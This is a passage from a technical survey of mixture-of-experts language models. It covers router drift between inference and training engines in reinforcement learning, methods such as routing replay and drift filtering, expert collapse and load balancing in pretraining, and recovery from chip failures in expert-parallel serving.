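In principle, the correction should use the probability of the whole answer, since the reward is for the whole answer. But that requires multiplying thousands of per-token ratios, and an error of 0.1% in the same direction on each of 10,000 tokens would compound to a factor of about 22,000. Training algorithms therefore correct each token separately. Zheng and colleagues show that this is a good approximation only while the ratios stay close to 1. Router drift can push them away from 1.

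GRPO in its original form doesn't account for the engine mismatch. If the engines choose different experts, GRPO attributes tokens to experts that didn't generate them, and adjusts those experts. In one of Ma and colleagues' runs, the mismatch grew until, after 60 updates, the engines' probabilities differed by more than a factor of two for more than 10% of tokens. The model's performance collapsed at about that point. Most of the collapses they saw came with a similar mismatch, but that doesn't show which caused which.

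### Replaying the recorded experts

To test the cause directly, Ma and colleagues made the training engine use the generating engine's experts during training itself. They call the method Rollout Routing Replay, or R3. It works as follows:

1. While the model writes an answer, the generating engine records which experts ran for each token at each layer. Ma and colleagues call this record a mask.
2. During training, the router calculates its scores as usual, but the engine skips the top-k choice and takes the experts from the mask.
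3. The rest of the layer works as usual. Each recorded expert's share of the output still depends on its current score, so the training signal reaches the router as well as the experts.

In the earlier worked example, suppose the generating engine chose experts A and B, but rounding in the training engine put C just ahead of B. Without replay, the training engine would run A and C, and the layer's output would be 0.19. With replay, it runs A and B and gets 1.81, as in the generating engine.

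The masks take up 1/128 as much memory as the attention data that the generating engine already stores for each token. Over ten training steps, R3 increased the time per token by 3.45%.

Ma and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B for up to 180 steps and tested them every five steps on four sets of maths problems. They compared R3 with GRPO, GSPO and truncated importance sampling (TIS). GSPO calculates one ratio for a whole answer instead of one per token. TIS corrects for the engine mismatch but caps the correction, here at 2.

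| Starting model | Updates per batch | Method | Best average score | Collapse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuned | 8 | GRPO | 48.84 | step 120 |
| Fine-tuned | 8 | GSPO | 66.76 | none |
| Fine-tuned | 8 | GRPO + R3 | 68.05 | none |
| Fine-tuned | 8 | GSPO + R3 | 69.00 | none |
| Fine-tuned | 1 | GRPO | 62.23 | step 60 |
| Fine-tuned | 1 | GRPO + TIS | 66.24 | step 105 |
| Fine-tuned | 1 | GRPO + R3 | 71.83 | none |
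| Fine-tuned | 1 | GRPO + TIS + R3 | 70.14 | none |
| Base | 1 | GRPO | 61.69 | step 105 |
| Base | 1 | GRPO + TIS | 69.22 | none |
| Base | 1 | GRPO + R3 | 70.73 | none |
| Base | 1 | GRPO + TIS + R3 | 69.17 | none |

No run with R3 collapsed, and R3 raised the best score in all three settings. GSPO and TIS sometimes prevented collapse too, and R3's lead over them ranges from 1.3 to 5.6 points. Each score is the best that a run reached, so a run that collapsed is still scored at its peak.

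R3 also helped on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. GRPO alone reached 31.8% and collapsed at about step 90, and adding R3 raised the score to 38.6% and prevented the collapse. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, an older MoE model, R3 again prevented a collapse and raised the maths score from 23.55 to 26.43.

Ma and colleagues tried the simpler idea of freezing the router's weights, but the run still collapsed at around step 120. Freezing doesn't stop flips, because the engines still round differently and the token vectors that reach the router keep changing as the rest of the model learns.

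### The objection to replay

During replay, the training engine calculates probabilities using the current weights and old routes. After training, the model's router chooses its own experts again, so Zheng and colleagues point out that replay improves a slightly different model from the one developers want. In *Router Drift Control*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trace the effect on individual experts. An expert learns nothing from a token if the current router would choose it but the recorded mask leaves it out.

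Ma and colleagues count the same fact as an advantage, because only the experts that helped generate a token are updated on it. The two descriptions are compatible. Experiments are needed to determine whether the instability that replay prevents does more harm than the bias it adds.

Zheng and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team used hundreds of thousands of GPU hours on a model fine-tuned from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. They compared R3 with R2, the team's earlier form of replay. R2 records the experts that the training engine itself chose before the updates, so it addresses staleness but not the mismatch between engines.

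With one update per batch, R3 reduced the divergence between the engines but didn't improve the scores. The correction for engine mismatch mattered much more, and without it training collapsed quickly even with R3. R2 did better than R3 with two updates per batch, but R3 did better with four or eight, and R2 failed to keep training stable at the high end. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the benefit outweighs the bias only when the answers are stale.

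This contradicts Ma and colleagues, who found large gains from R3 with one update per batch. Zheng and colleagues suggest the results may differ because the earlier runs stopped at 180 steps and generated text in BF16, which made the mismatch smaller than in FP8.

### Alternatives to replay

Jin and colleagues leave the routing unchanged and discard the answers whose routing differs most between generation and training. For each answer, they count how often each expert ran in each layer during generation and during training, measure the distance between the two patterns, and average it over the layers. They drop the 8% of answers with the largest average distance, comparing only answers of similar length, and apply TIS to the rest.

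They tested the method on Qwen3-30B-A3B, generating text in FP8. The table gives each method's average score on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a maths competition for American high-school students. In the asynchronous setting, generation and training run at the same time, so the answers come from older versions of the model.

| Setting | GRPO | GRPO + R3 | GRPO + TIS | GRPO + TIS + filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
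| 1 update per batch | 71.5 | 70.2 | 75.7 | 75.5 |
| 4 updates per batch | 56.5 | 63.9 | 65.5 | 67.0 |
| 16 updates per batch | 46.7 | 54.9 | 66.8 | 72.1 |
| Asynchronous | 57.1 | 60.9 | 59.9 | 65.4 |

R3 again brought no gain with one update per batch. TIS, which doesn't account for routing, beat R3 in three of the four settings. Filtering didn't improve TIS when the answers were fresh, but it added about five points when they were stalest. Jin and colleagues didn't test R3 together with TIS, so the difference between the last two columns is the fairest measure of the filter.

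The drift score also misses some routing changes because it compares totals over a whole answer. If one token switches from expert B to expert C and another switches from C to B, the changes cancel out.

In *PR²*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026) keep replay but try to predict how the router will change. They give each router a small matrix that learns how the router's scores shift over the updates on a batch. The model uses the predicted experts when generating text, and training replays them. By the end of training with two updates per batch, the recorded experts matched the current router's choice in 91.5% of cases, compared with 88.8% for R2 and 76.9% for plain GRPO.

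On Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, the average maths score rose from 37.6% with R2 to 46.8% with predictive replay. A nine-point gain is surprising for such a small improvement in matching, and the gains on other models were much smaller, at 1.2 points on Moonlight and 0.8 on the smaller OLMoE. The baselines were also weak. The best AIME 2024 score in these experiments was 47.7%, while Ma and colleagues reached 50.6% from the same starting model with plain GRPO, even though that run later collapsed. They trained on more problems, so the results aren't directly comparable, but predictive replay might gain less over a stronger baseline.

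Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts*, reduce the influence of tokens whose routing has shifted. They take the experts that ran under the old weights and compare the router's scores for them before and after the update:

$$\gamma = \exp\left(-\,\text{average of } \left|\ln r_{\text{new}} - \ln r_{\text{old}}\right|\right)$$

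Here $r$ is the router's score for one expert, and the average is over the chosen experts and the layers. If every score rises by 10%, $\gamma$ is 0.91 and the token contributes about 9% less. A floor limits how far $\gamma$ can fall; a floor of 0.2 suppressed too many useful tokens. The method targets staleness, because it compares two versions of the weights rather than two engines.

The average score on five maths benchmarks was 77.1, slightly above GSPO's 76.4. GRPO averaged 71.5, and the model before training averaged 74.2. Zhang and colleagues also tried freezing the router and replaying routes. They rejected both, writing that freezing made the model less able to adapt and that replay restricted exploration.

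### Routing noise as a way to explore

He, Lin and colleagues (2026) cause routing flips on purpose in *Expert-Space Exploration in MoE Reinforcement Learning*. GRPO trains a model on the differences between its answers to the same problem, so the model learns nothing when the answers are all right or all wrong. Developers usually vary the answers by picking each token partly at random. Adding noise to the router's scores also varies them, but it lowers accuracy if it sends tokens to unsuitable experts.

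He and colleagues therefore restrict the noise. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the four highest-scoring experts always run, and the model picks the other four from the next 16 after adding noise to their scores. The noise is stronger when a few experts score far above the rest, and weaker when the scores are nearly level. Training then uses R3 to replay the experts that ran. The table shows the average accuracy of single answers on four maths benchmarks.

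| Model | GRPO | GRPO + R3 | GSPO | Routing noise + R3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 38.9 | 39.7 | 41.6 | 42.1 |
| Sigma-20B-A0.5B | 20.4 | 20.1 | 20.5 | 21.1 |
| Moonlight-16B-A3B | 27.5 | 21.8 | 27.4 | 28.8 |

Routing noise scored highest on all three models, though it beat GSPO by only half a point on two of them. R3 without the noise lowered Moonlight's score by 5.7 points. Moonlight had the smallest engine mismatch in Ma and colleagues' measurements, so replay may have had little to correct while replay's bias remained. This is a guess based on two separate studies, neither of which tested it.

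When He and colleagues set the noise scale to 0.8 without keeping the top four experts, accuracy on Qwen3-30B-A3B fell to about 32%. Keeping those experts held accuracy above the result for R3 alone up to a noise scale of 4.

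## Unstable routing and weak experts during pretraining

A router also changes its choices during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Every update shifts the router's weights and the token vectors it reads, so the same token can go to one expert early in training and to another later. This drift distorts the training signal in reinforcement learning, but in pretraining it mostly wastes updates, because a token trains whichever expert handles it at the time, and the finished model may send that token to a different one.

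### Routing fluctuation

*StableMoE* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2022) uses the term routing fluctuation for tokens switching experts during training. It measured this in a model that sends each token to one expert. About 41% of the tokens in a validation set changed expert at least once after the first fifth of training, 29% after the halfway point and 15% in the last fifth.

Their remedy, StableMoE, has two training stages:

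1. For the first tenth of training, the router learns as usual, with a penalty for uneven loads. A second, much smaller router learns to copy its choices by looking only at the token's identity.
2. For the rest of training, and afterwards in use, the small router makes the choices with its weights frozen. A given token now always goes to the same expert.

The drawback is that routing no longer depends on context, so the word "bank" goes to the same expert in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. The table gives perplexity (lower is better) on test text for models of two sizes. Each MoE model has a single MoE layer.

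| Model | How it picks the expert | Smaller models | Larger models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dense, without the extra experts | – | 22.58 | 18.19 |
| Switch Transformer | learned router | 19.20 | 16.21 |
| BASE Layer | learned router, tokens shared out equally | 19.69 | 15.75 |
| Hash Layer | fixed rule from the start | 19.25 | 15.79 |
| StableMoE | learned, then frozen | 18.93 | 15.59 |

Hash Layer's routing never fluctuates, yet it only matched Switch Transformer at the smaller size and beat it by 0.42 at the larger one. Fixing the routes helped somewhat, and learning them before fixing them helped a little more. A dense model with the same total parameters as the smaller MoE models reached 17.63, better than all of them.

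Fan, Messmer and Jaggi (2024), in *Towards an Empirical Understanding of MoE Design Choices*, trained small models that run two of four experts per token in every layer. Perplexity on multilingual Wikipedia was 9.907 with a learned router and 9.810 with a random router that they never trained. When they replaced the router with a new random one at every training step, perplexity rose to 11.752, above the 10.831 of a dense model with equal active parameters.

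Replacing the router at every step therefore eliminated the whole benefit of extra experts, whereas a fixed, untrained router preserved it. Experts seem to need some consistency in the tokens they receive. Ordinary routing fluctuation is far milder, though, so the modest gains from StableMoE are probably a better guide to how much it hurts performance.

### Counting flips between updates

In *ReMoE*, Wang, Zhu and Chen (2024) measured how much routing changes in a single training update. They took a fixed set of tokens and noted, for each token, layer and expert, whether the expert ran. The flip rate is the share of these on/off states that change from one update to the next:

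$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{\text{states that changed}}{\text{layers} \times \text{tokens} \times \text{experts}}$$

Multiplying by the number of experts gives the flip count, the average number of experts that switch on or off for one token at one layer. If a model runs one expert per token, every change of expert counts twice because one switches off and another switches on, so a flip count of 0.1 means that 5% of tokens changed expert.

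One study compared ordinary top-k routing with its own ReLU router in models with 182M active parameters. With 16 or 32 experts, top-k routing had two to three times the flip rate of the ReLU router throughout training. With eight experts, top-k's flip rate was also higher, but the gap narrowed as the updates got smaller. Top-k routing's flip count rose with the number of experts, while the ReLU router's stayed the same.

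The ReLU router, described earlier as an alternative to smoothed top-k routing, uses an expert's score as its weight if the score is positive and skips the expert otherwise. Routing flips are fewer with this router, and each has less effect because an expert switches on or off only when its weight is near zero. Under top-1 routing, an update that moves two softmax weights from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51) replaces one expert at weight 0.51 with another at weight 0.51. Under ReLU routing, the same kind of swap might take the weights from (0.01, 0) to (0, 0.01).

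The number of experts that run can vary in this design. Wang and colleagues control the average with a penalty on the total weight. They multiply the penalty's strength by 1.2 whenever too many experts are running and divide it by 1.2 whenever too few are.

After 30 billion training tokens, the ReLU model averaged 40.03% on seven question-answering and language tasks, compared with 39.67% for top-k routing and 38.20% for a dense model with the same number of active parameters. Fewer flips probably don't explain all of this small gain, because the ReLU model also keeps most experts running for roughly the first 100 training steps. When Wang and colleagues gave the top-k model a similar start, it closed about half the gap in validation loss with eight experts and just under a third with 128.

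### How a router collapses

Fluctuation spreads a token's training over several experts, whereas expert collapse concentrates almost all training on a few.

Collapse reinforces itself because an expert that starts with slightly higher scores by chance receives more tokens, improves faster and gets still higher scores. The other experts receive fewer tokens and fall further behind. The imbalance can exist before training begins. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, in *Depth scaling and Muon enable balanced expert usage in MoE training*, trace it to the token vectors that enter the router. If those vectors are all similar, a random router gives them similar scores and sends them to the same experts.

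Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026), in *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, work out when a router collapses and how it recovers. Most of their theory concerns a simplified layer with one input and one target output. The router mixes all the experts with softmax weights instead of picking the top $k$.

If the experts stay fixed, the router can do no better than the weighted average of their outputs that lies closest to the target. For example, if three experts output the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the target is (0.4, −0.5), the closest mixture is 60% of the first expert and 40% of the second. Once the loss is low enough that training can't settle at a worse mixture, the third expert's weight approaches zero.

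Xu and colleagues prove that if the experts learn too, however slowly, every expert ends up with some positive weight in the long run. But over any fixed stretch of training, a layer whose experts learn slowly enough behaves almost exactly like one with fixed experts. A router can therefore look collapsed for a very long time in a system that will eventually recover.

### How long recovery takes

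Recovery is slow because an expert with a tiny weight gets a tiny training signal. With two experts, let $p$ be the neglected expert's weight and $\Delta$ its advantage, meaning how much more the loss would fall if weight moved to it than if weight moved to its rival. Then

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2p^2(1-p)^2\Delta$$

The weight appears squared for two reasons. The loss barely depends on the score of an expert that contributes almost nothing, so training changes that score only slightly. A given change in the score also has little effect on a weight that is already small. The recovery time is therefore roughly proportional to $1/p$.

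A neglected expert can recover faster in a layer with more experts. If the experts with the largest weights perform worst, training lowers their scores, and the softmax shifts some of their weight to the other experts. The neglected expert then gains weight without any advantage of its own, and its recovery time grows only with the logarithm of $1/p$. The table gives the time to recover to a weight of 5% under both formulas, with each driving force held at 1. The units are arbitrary, so only the growth down each column is meaningful.

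| Starting weight | Time if the expert must win by its own advantage | Time if the busiest experts are losing ground |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 42 | 1.7 |
| 0.1% | 494 | 4.0 |
| 0.01% | 4,996 | 6.3 |

Top-k routing probably makes matters worse than the theory suggests, because a token doesn't train the experts outside its top $k$ at all.

Xu and colleagues also tested a small real model with six layers, eight experts per layer and two experts per token, trained on news articles without load balancing. They lowered one expert's average weight to between 0.5% and 4% and waited for it to return to 5%. In a second copy of each run, they removed the difference between the training signals that the neglected expert and a popular one received from one category of news.

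The average wait rose from 796 steps to 840, counting runs that hadn't recovered as 1,024 steps. When each expert could take only a limited number of tokens per batch, it rose from 811 to 870. So the signal from that category helps a neglected expert recover, but the wait increased by only 6% or 7%. The long waits in the unmodified runs are perhaps the more useful result, since many of the experts had not recovered when the runs ended.

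### Two ways to balance the load

Developers usually prevent collapse by adding a penalty to the training loss. Over a batch of tokens, let $f_i$ be the fraction of tokens for which expert $i$ runs, $P_i$ its average routing weight and $n$ the number of experts. Teng, Li and Wen (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training*, give the common form:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \, n \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i P_i$$

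With four experts, top-1 routing and perfect balance, every $f_i$ and $P_i$ is 1/4, and the sum multiplied by $n$ is 1. If one expert gets 70% of the tokens and the weight, and the others get 10% each, it is 2.08. The fractions $f_i$ are counts, which training can't adjust directly, so the penalty works by lowering the weights $P_i$, most strongly for the experts with the most tokens. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much balance matters compared with predicting text.

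The penalty can pull against the task, because it pushes a token away from a busy expert even when that expert is the best one for it. An alternative leaves the loss alone. The software adds a bias $b_i$ to each expert's score before the top-k choice and adjusts it after every batch:

$$b_i \leftarrow b_i + u \cdot \text{sign}(\bar{n} - n_i)$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of tokens expert $i$ received, $\bar{n}$ is the average and $u$ is a small step. If an expert received fewer tokens than average, its score rises by $u$ for the next batch, however large the shortfall. With a step of 0.001, raising an expert's score by 0.05 takes 50 batches.

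The bias avoids a conflict within the loss, but it still overrides the router's choices. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in a post on training very sparse models, examined the bias in Kimi K3, which runs 16 of 896 experts. In some layers the bias displaced the router's top choice for more than 70% of tokens, and it occasionally promoted experts that the router had ranked below 400th. This does not show that the promoted experts perform badly, since the model trained with the bias in place.

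The effect of the load-balancing penalty also depends on which tokens are counted. *Demons in the Detail* points out that training frameworks usually compute the penalty over a micro-batch, the small group of texts that one set of chips handles at a time. The paper describes the result as balance within each text, so a passage of pure computer code has to spread its tokens evenly over all the experts, and no expert can specialize in code. Computing each expert's share of tokens over the whole batch removes this pressure, because code and poetry can go to different experts while the totals stay even.

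### Does collapse hurt?

The evidence that collapse damages a model is mixed. Fan and colleagues trained one model with load balancing and another without it. Without balancing, the experts in the early and late layers collapsed, but validation perplexity was nearly the same, at 10.674 compared with 10.667 with balancing.

The balanced figure matches the result for Fan and colleagues' models that route whole passages instead of single tokens. The extra experts in those models had improved perplexity by less than 0.2 over a dense model with the same active parameters, which reached 10.831, so there was little improvement to lose. Token-by-token routing, the usual kind, improved it by 0.9. The models were also small, with four experts, and Fan and colleagues had the resources for only one run of each.

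*ReMoE* tests token-by-token routing with eight experts, one of which runs per token. The top-k model averaged 39.67% on the seven tasks with balancing and 37.67% without it, while the dense model scored 38.20%. Collapse eliminated the MoE model's lead over the dense one. So the damage seems to depend on how much the unused experts would have contributed.

### What token counts miss

Most training teams watch for collapse by counting tokens. A common statistic, MaxVio, measures how far the busiest expert exceeds the average:

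$$\text{MaxVio} = \frac{\text{largest load} - \text{average load}}{\text{average load}}$$

Li, Jin and colleagues show in a 2026 post that this number can look fine while a layer collapses. Their models had about 50B total parameters, 1B active parameters and 512 experts per layer. They kept the formula but replaced each expert's token count with its share of the weight in the layer's output.

In an example with four experts and four tokens, each token goes to two experts. Experts A and B handle two of the tokens, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and experts C and D handle the other two with the same weights. Each expert receives two tokens, so the count-based MaxVio is 0. But A's weights add up to 1.8, while the average total per expert is 1, so the weight-based MaxVio is 0.8. B and D receive as many tokens as A and C but learn little from them, because the training signal that reaches an expert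 is proportional to its weight.

Li and colleagues found this kind of collapse in the last layer of models trained with a large router z-loss, a penalty that keeps the router's scores small. The penalty was originally meant to prevent numerical errors, but many developers also use it for balancing, which Li and colleagues consider a mistake.

In early layers, by contrast, experts received equal numbers of tokens but never became usefully different from one another. Routers there scored the last expert chosen only slightly below the top one. Flips in these layers are probably frequent but harmless, because the model gains little from having many experts there.

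### Untrained experts in the lower layers

Jin and colleagues describe a more extreme collapse in their August post. Their main test model has about 60B total parameters, 1B active ones and 31 MoE layers. Each MoE layer runs 8 of 768 routed experts plus one shared expert. They made the model sparser than most current ones to bring out the problem.

In the lower layers, the magnitude of the routed experts' parameters grew at first, then shrank to less than a tenth of its initial value. Training loss kept falling normally, and the load-balancing figures eventually looked healthy. Yet when Jin and colleagues switched off every routed expert in an affected layer, the model performed barely any worse. The layer had in effect become dense, with only the shared expert contributing.

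Part of the explanation lies in AdamW, the usual algorithm for updating a model's weights. It divides each parameter's average gradient (the direction and strength of the training signal) by the gradient's typical recent size plus a small constant $\epsilon$, usually $10^{-8}$. The division keeps steps about equally large whether gradients are big or small. But if the typical gradient is only $10^{-9}$, the constant dominates and the step shrinks to a factor of

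$$\frac{10^{-9}}{10^{-9} + 10^{-8}} \approx 0.09$$

of its normal size. Weight decay, which shrinks every parameter a little at each step, continues at full strength, so the experts wither.

Lowering $\epsilon$ to $10^{-12}$, or switching to the Muon optimizer, kept the weights at a healthy size but didn't improve the model's scores on downstream tasks. The experts still weren't useful, apparently because the rest of the network had learned within the first few thousand steps to do without them. After that, almost no training signal reached them.

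Making the lower layers necessary during that early period did work. Jin and colleagues added a temporary loss to the first MoE layer, which had to predict the next token from its own output alone. In a model with 180B total parameters, they kept this loss on for 4,000 of 135,000 steps. It prevented the collapse and raised scores on the broad knowledge tests MMLU and MMLU-Pro by 2.8 and 4.8 points.

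They also found collapsed layers in released models, including MiMo-v2.5-pro, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8-Max. Such layers can mislead robustness tests, because routing flips would do no harm where the experts do nothing. Switching off all the routed experts in a layer is a simple way to check whether it has collapsed.

### Too much balance

Strong load balancing can flatten the router's preferences. *When Load-Balancing Goes Too Far* (Kapusuzoglu, Pryor and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which runs 4 of 32 experts, with Mixtral, and gives a balancing coefficient $\lambda$ of 0.9 for gpt-oss-20b and about 0.001 for Mixtral.

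Kapusuzoglu and colleagues measured the entropy of the router's softmax weights for each token. Entropy is zero if one expert has all the weight and reaches its maximum if all experts have equal weight. The average was 91% of the maximum in gpt-oss-20b and 74% in Mixtral, so the router in gpt-oss-20b barely distinguishes between experts for any given token. That suggests narrow routing margins and frequent flips, though they measured neither. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that the coefficient is responsible for the difference.

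Kapusuzoglu and colleagues tested whether the experts in such a model are interchangeable by removing a quarter of them, chosen by several methods. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text and accuracy on GSM8K (school maths problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). REAP keeps the experts with the most weight and the largest outputs, while MESA, the team's own method, protects whichever subject stands to lose most.

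| Experts removed | Perplexity | GSM8K | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 126 | 88.9% | 64.5% |
| A quarter, at random | 41 | 78.5% | – |
| A quarter, by REAP | 145 | 89.3% | 47.7% |
| A quarter, by MESA | 107 | 92.9% | 65.5% |

The choice of which experts to remove mattered a great deal. REAP preserved maths performance but lost 17 points on science. The paper illustrates how this can happen with an expert that handles 3.1% of all tokens but might receive 3.8% of maths tokens and 2.4% of code tokens. The expert looks ordinary when averaged over subjects, so pruning by an average score can remove an expert that one subject needs.

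The perplexity results are stranger, because deleting experts at random cut perplexity by two thirds but lowered maths accuracy. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues attribute this to flat routing, since the same methods worsened both perplexity and accuracy on Mixtral. But a perplexity of 126 is very poor for a model this capable. OpenAI tuned the model to reason and answer questions, so continuing raw Wikipedia text may be a bad test of it.

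Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) suggest why a balancing penalty might weaken specialisation. A router is a linear map, so tokens with similar vectors go to similar experts, and any specialisation comes from the vectors it receives. They prove that the penalty suppresses directions that token vectors share, since these would push all tokens towards the same experts.

### Why equal traffic doesn't make experts equally good

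Load balancing ensures that experts receive tokens, but not that they learn from them, as the small weights and vanishing gradients above show. It also doesn't ensure that an expert that does well on its own tokens can handle those normally sent to another expert, which is what matters after a routing flip. Lv, Ma and colleagues (2026) make the related point in *Coupling Experts and Routers in Mixture-of-Experts via an Auxiliary Loss* that standard training has no explicit constraint that matches the router's choices to the experts' abilities.

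Distributionally robust MoE training (DRMoET), from Teng and colleagues, tries to strengthen weak experts directly. It is based on distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model to do well on its worst group of examples instead of on average. These groups are usually chosen in advance, for instance by topic. In DRMoET, each group consists of the tokens that the router currently sends to one expert in one layer.

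The method runs as follows at every training step:

1. The model processes the batch as usual, which gives a prediction loss for each token.
2. Each chosen expert gets credit for a token equal to its routing weight times the length of its output vector, $c_i(x) = g_i \, \lVert E_i(x) \rVert$. An expert that contributed more to the layer's output takes more of the blame.
3. The expert's attributed loss is the sum of credit times loss over the tokens it handled, divided by the number $N$ of all tokens in the batch:

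$$\ell_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j \,:\, i \text{ ran on } j} c_i(x_j) \cdot \text{loss}_j$$

4. The software keeps a slow running average $\hat{\ell}_i$ of this figure and updates a priority $\mu_i$ for each expert. The priorities in a layer add up to one, and $\eta$ sets how strongly they respond:

$$\mu \leftarrow \text{softmax}(\mu + \eta \, \hat{\ell})$$

5. Training then minimises the sum of $\mu_i \ell_i$ over all experts and layers.

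Step 5 treats the credits and priorities as constants, so the procedure amounts to multiplying each token's ordinary loss by a weight. The weight is large if the token passed through experts with high priority or large outputs. The procedure does not change the router or the top-k rule, and it adds little computation.

Step 3 treats a high loss as a sign of a weak expert, but the loss can also be high because the tokens are hard to predict. When Teng and colleagues sorted the ordinary model's experts by traffic, the busiest third or so had the highest loss (3.176) and the least used had the lowest (3.072). If low traffic by itself made experts weak, the order should be reversed.

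Step 4 may also have less effect than it appears to. In the best run on the smaller model, $\eta$ was 0.001. For one expert's priority to exceed another's by just 10%, its attributed loss would have to be about 90 higher, while the loss on a token is typically 2 or 3. The attributed loss also depends on the length of the experts' outputs, but unless those outputs are enormous, the priorities stay almost equal. Most of the effect would then come from the credit in step 2. An ablation by Teng and colleagues is consistent with this. When they left the output length out of the credit, the gain on five tasks shrank from 1.7 points to 0.4.

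### Results of DRMoET

Teng and colleagues trained models of two sizes with the FLAME-MoE recipe, an open setup for MoE research. The ordinary and DRMoET runs used the balancing penalty, and a third set used bias updates instead. The table gives the average score on seven tasks, mostly commonsense and school science questions.

| Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Balancing penalty | Bias updates | DRMoET |
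| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 746M | 290M | 33.5B | 0.5403 | 0.5084 | 0.5523 |
| 10.3B | 1.7B | 67B | 0.6625 | 0.6431 | 0.6767 |

At the larger size, the gain is 1.4 points. About two thirds of it comes from two tasks, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to), while scores on two of the seven tasks fell very slightly. The scores have no error bars. On the smaller model, four settings of $\eta$ gave averages between 0.5444 and 0.5523, a spread two thirds as large as the best gain, so some of the improvement may be luck in picking the best run.

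The poor results for bias updates are weak evidence against the method. Teng and colleagues suspect that their small batches hurt its performance on the smaller model, and several of the largest MoE models use it successfully.

DRMoET made the experts more alike in quality. On the smaller model, the standard deviation of their losses fell by 8.6% and the worst expert's loss fell from 2.693 to 2.638, while the average stayed at 2.37. On text from six benchmarks outside the training data, the spread narrowed by only 2% and the average loss rose slightly, from 3.151 to 3.157.

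The method also needs load balancing to work well. Without the load-balancing penalty, the smaller DRMoET model scored 0.5448. An expert that receives no tokens has no attributed loss, so reweighting can't improve it.

### Forcing the wrong experts

To test misrouting, Teng and colleagues replaced each token's top $k$ experts with those in the middle of the router's ranking and measured the loss on text from six domains.

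| Model | Loss with normal routing | Loss with middle-ranked experts | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 3.187 | 7.249 | 4.06 |
| DRMoET | 3.182 | 7.071 | 3.89 |

DRMoET reduced the damage by 4.3%. Misrouting raised perplexity from 24 to about 1,400 in the ordinary model and to about 1,180 in the DRMoET model. Both models are unusable at those levels, so the difference between them is weak evidence about how they would cope with mild misrouting.

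The probe is much harsher than ordinary flips, although Teng and colleagues call it a realistic simulation of a router that makes plausible but imperfect choices. It replaces every routed expert for every token, whereas ordinary flips mostly swap one expert at the cut-off. In the OLMoE experiment described earlier, routing that kept only 32% of the original experts raised perplexity by 81%, compared with a nearly 60-fold increase under the probe.

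A gentler version would replace only the last chosen expert with the runner-up, first in one layer at a time and then in more layers until the loss starts to rise. That would show whether DRMoET helps with the flips that actually happen. The gain could be too small to notice, or it could be larger because DRMoET is more likely to have trained the runner-up.

None of these comparisons includes a dense model. A dense model has no experts to swap, so the probe can't be run on it, but it could be tested on the seven tasks and the unfamiliar text. The results show that one way of training an MoE model makes it slightly less fragile than another, but not whether either is more fragile than a dense model trained on the same data.

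## Losing experts when hardware fails

An expert becomes unavailable when the chip that stores it fails. Large MoE models run on dozens or hundreds of chips, and with most serving software the failure of any one chip stops the whole model.

### Why one chip takes the model down

In expert parallelism, each chip has a full copy of the attention part of every transformer block and handles its own share of requests. The experts take too much memory to copy to every chip, so each chip stores only some of them. Wang, Hakhamaneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Announcing DP Group Fault Tolerance for vLLM WideEP Deployments*, give a typical layout for DeepSeek-V3, which has 256 routed experts in each MoE layer. With 32 chips, each chip stores 8 experts from each of those layers.

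All 32 chips exchange token vectors and expert outputs at every MoE layer, for every token the model generates. If one chip stops, the others wait for data that never arrives. Every MoE layer also loses the 1/32 of its experts that were stored on that chip.

The software has to restore the missing experts and also repair whatever else depends on the number of chips, including the communication groups, the map of which chip holds which expert, and the compiled code (Alroy, Wu and colleagues, *Elastic Expert Parallelism in vLLM*, 2026). Most serving software fixes all of these at start-up. Wang and colleagues add that, by default, new requests keep going to the healthy chips in a broken group, where they fail too.

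Operators choose these wide groups to save money. *Expert-as-a-Service* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 fits on 16 chips with 80 GB of memory each, but that its developers recommend units of 320 chips for efficiency. Spreading the experts more thinly leaves each chip more memory for users' conversations, which allows larger batches. The benefit seems to level off, though. Wang and colleagues point to tests in which throughput per chip was similar with 32, 72 and 96 chips, and advise using the narrowest group that reaches full speed. Narrow groups suit their own software, Ray Serve, because it rebuilds a broken group while the other groups keep serving.

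Estimates of how often chips fail vary widely. Liu and colleagues recorded 8.8 failures a week on a cluster of 4,096 chips, or about one every ten days for a group of 320. Li and colleagues, who built Huawei's ReviveMoE, cite a rate from Meta's research clusters of one failure per 7.9 hours on 1,024 chips, or about one a day for 320. If every failure caused a restart of 348 seconds, the longest restart time that any of the systems below was compared against, the group would be down for about 4 minutes a week at the first rate and 39 minutes at the second. At either rate, each failure interrupts all of the group's users at once.

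### Three ways to recover

ReviveMoE avoids a full restart. It moves the failed chip's requests to healthy chips, rebuilds the communication groups without the failed chip, and then handles the lost experts in one of three ways.

The easiest way to recover a lost expert is to use a spare copy. Many operators already keep extra copies of busy experts to even out the load, so the software only has to remove the lost copies from its map of where experts are stored. But operators usually choose which experts to copy by popularity, so a rarely used expert may exist only on the chip that failed.

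The second way is to reload the lost weights from disk onto another chip. ReviveMoE can do this when attention and experts run on separate chips. It moves one attention chip's conversations elsewhere, deletes that chip's attention weights and loads the missing experts in their place.

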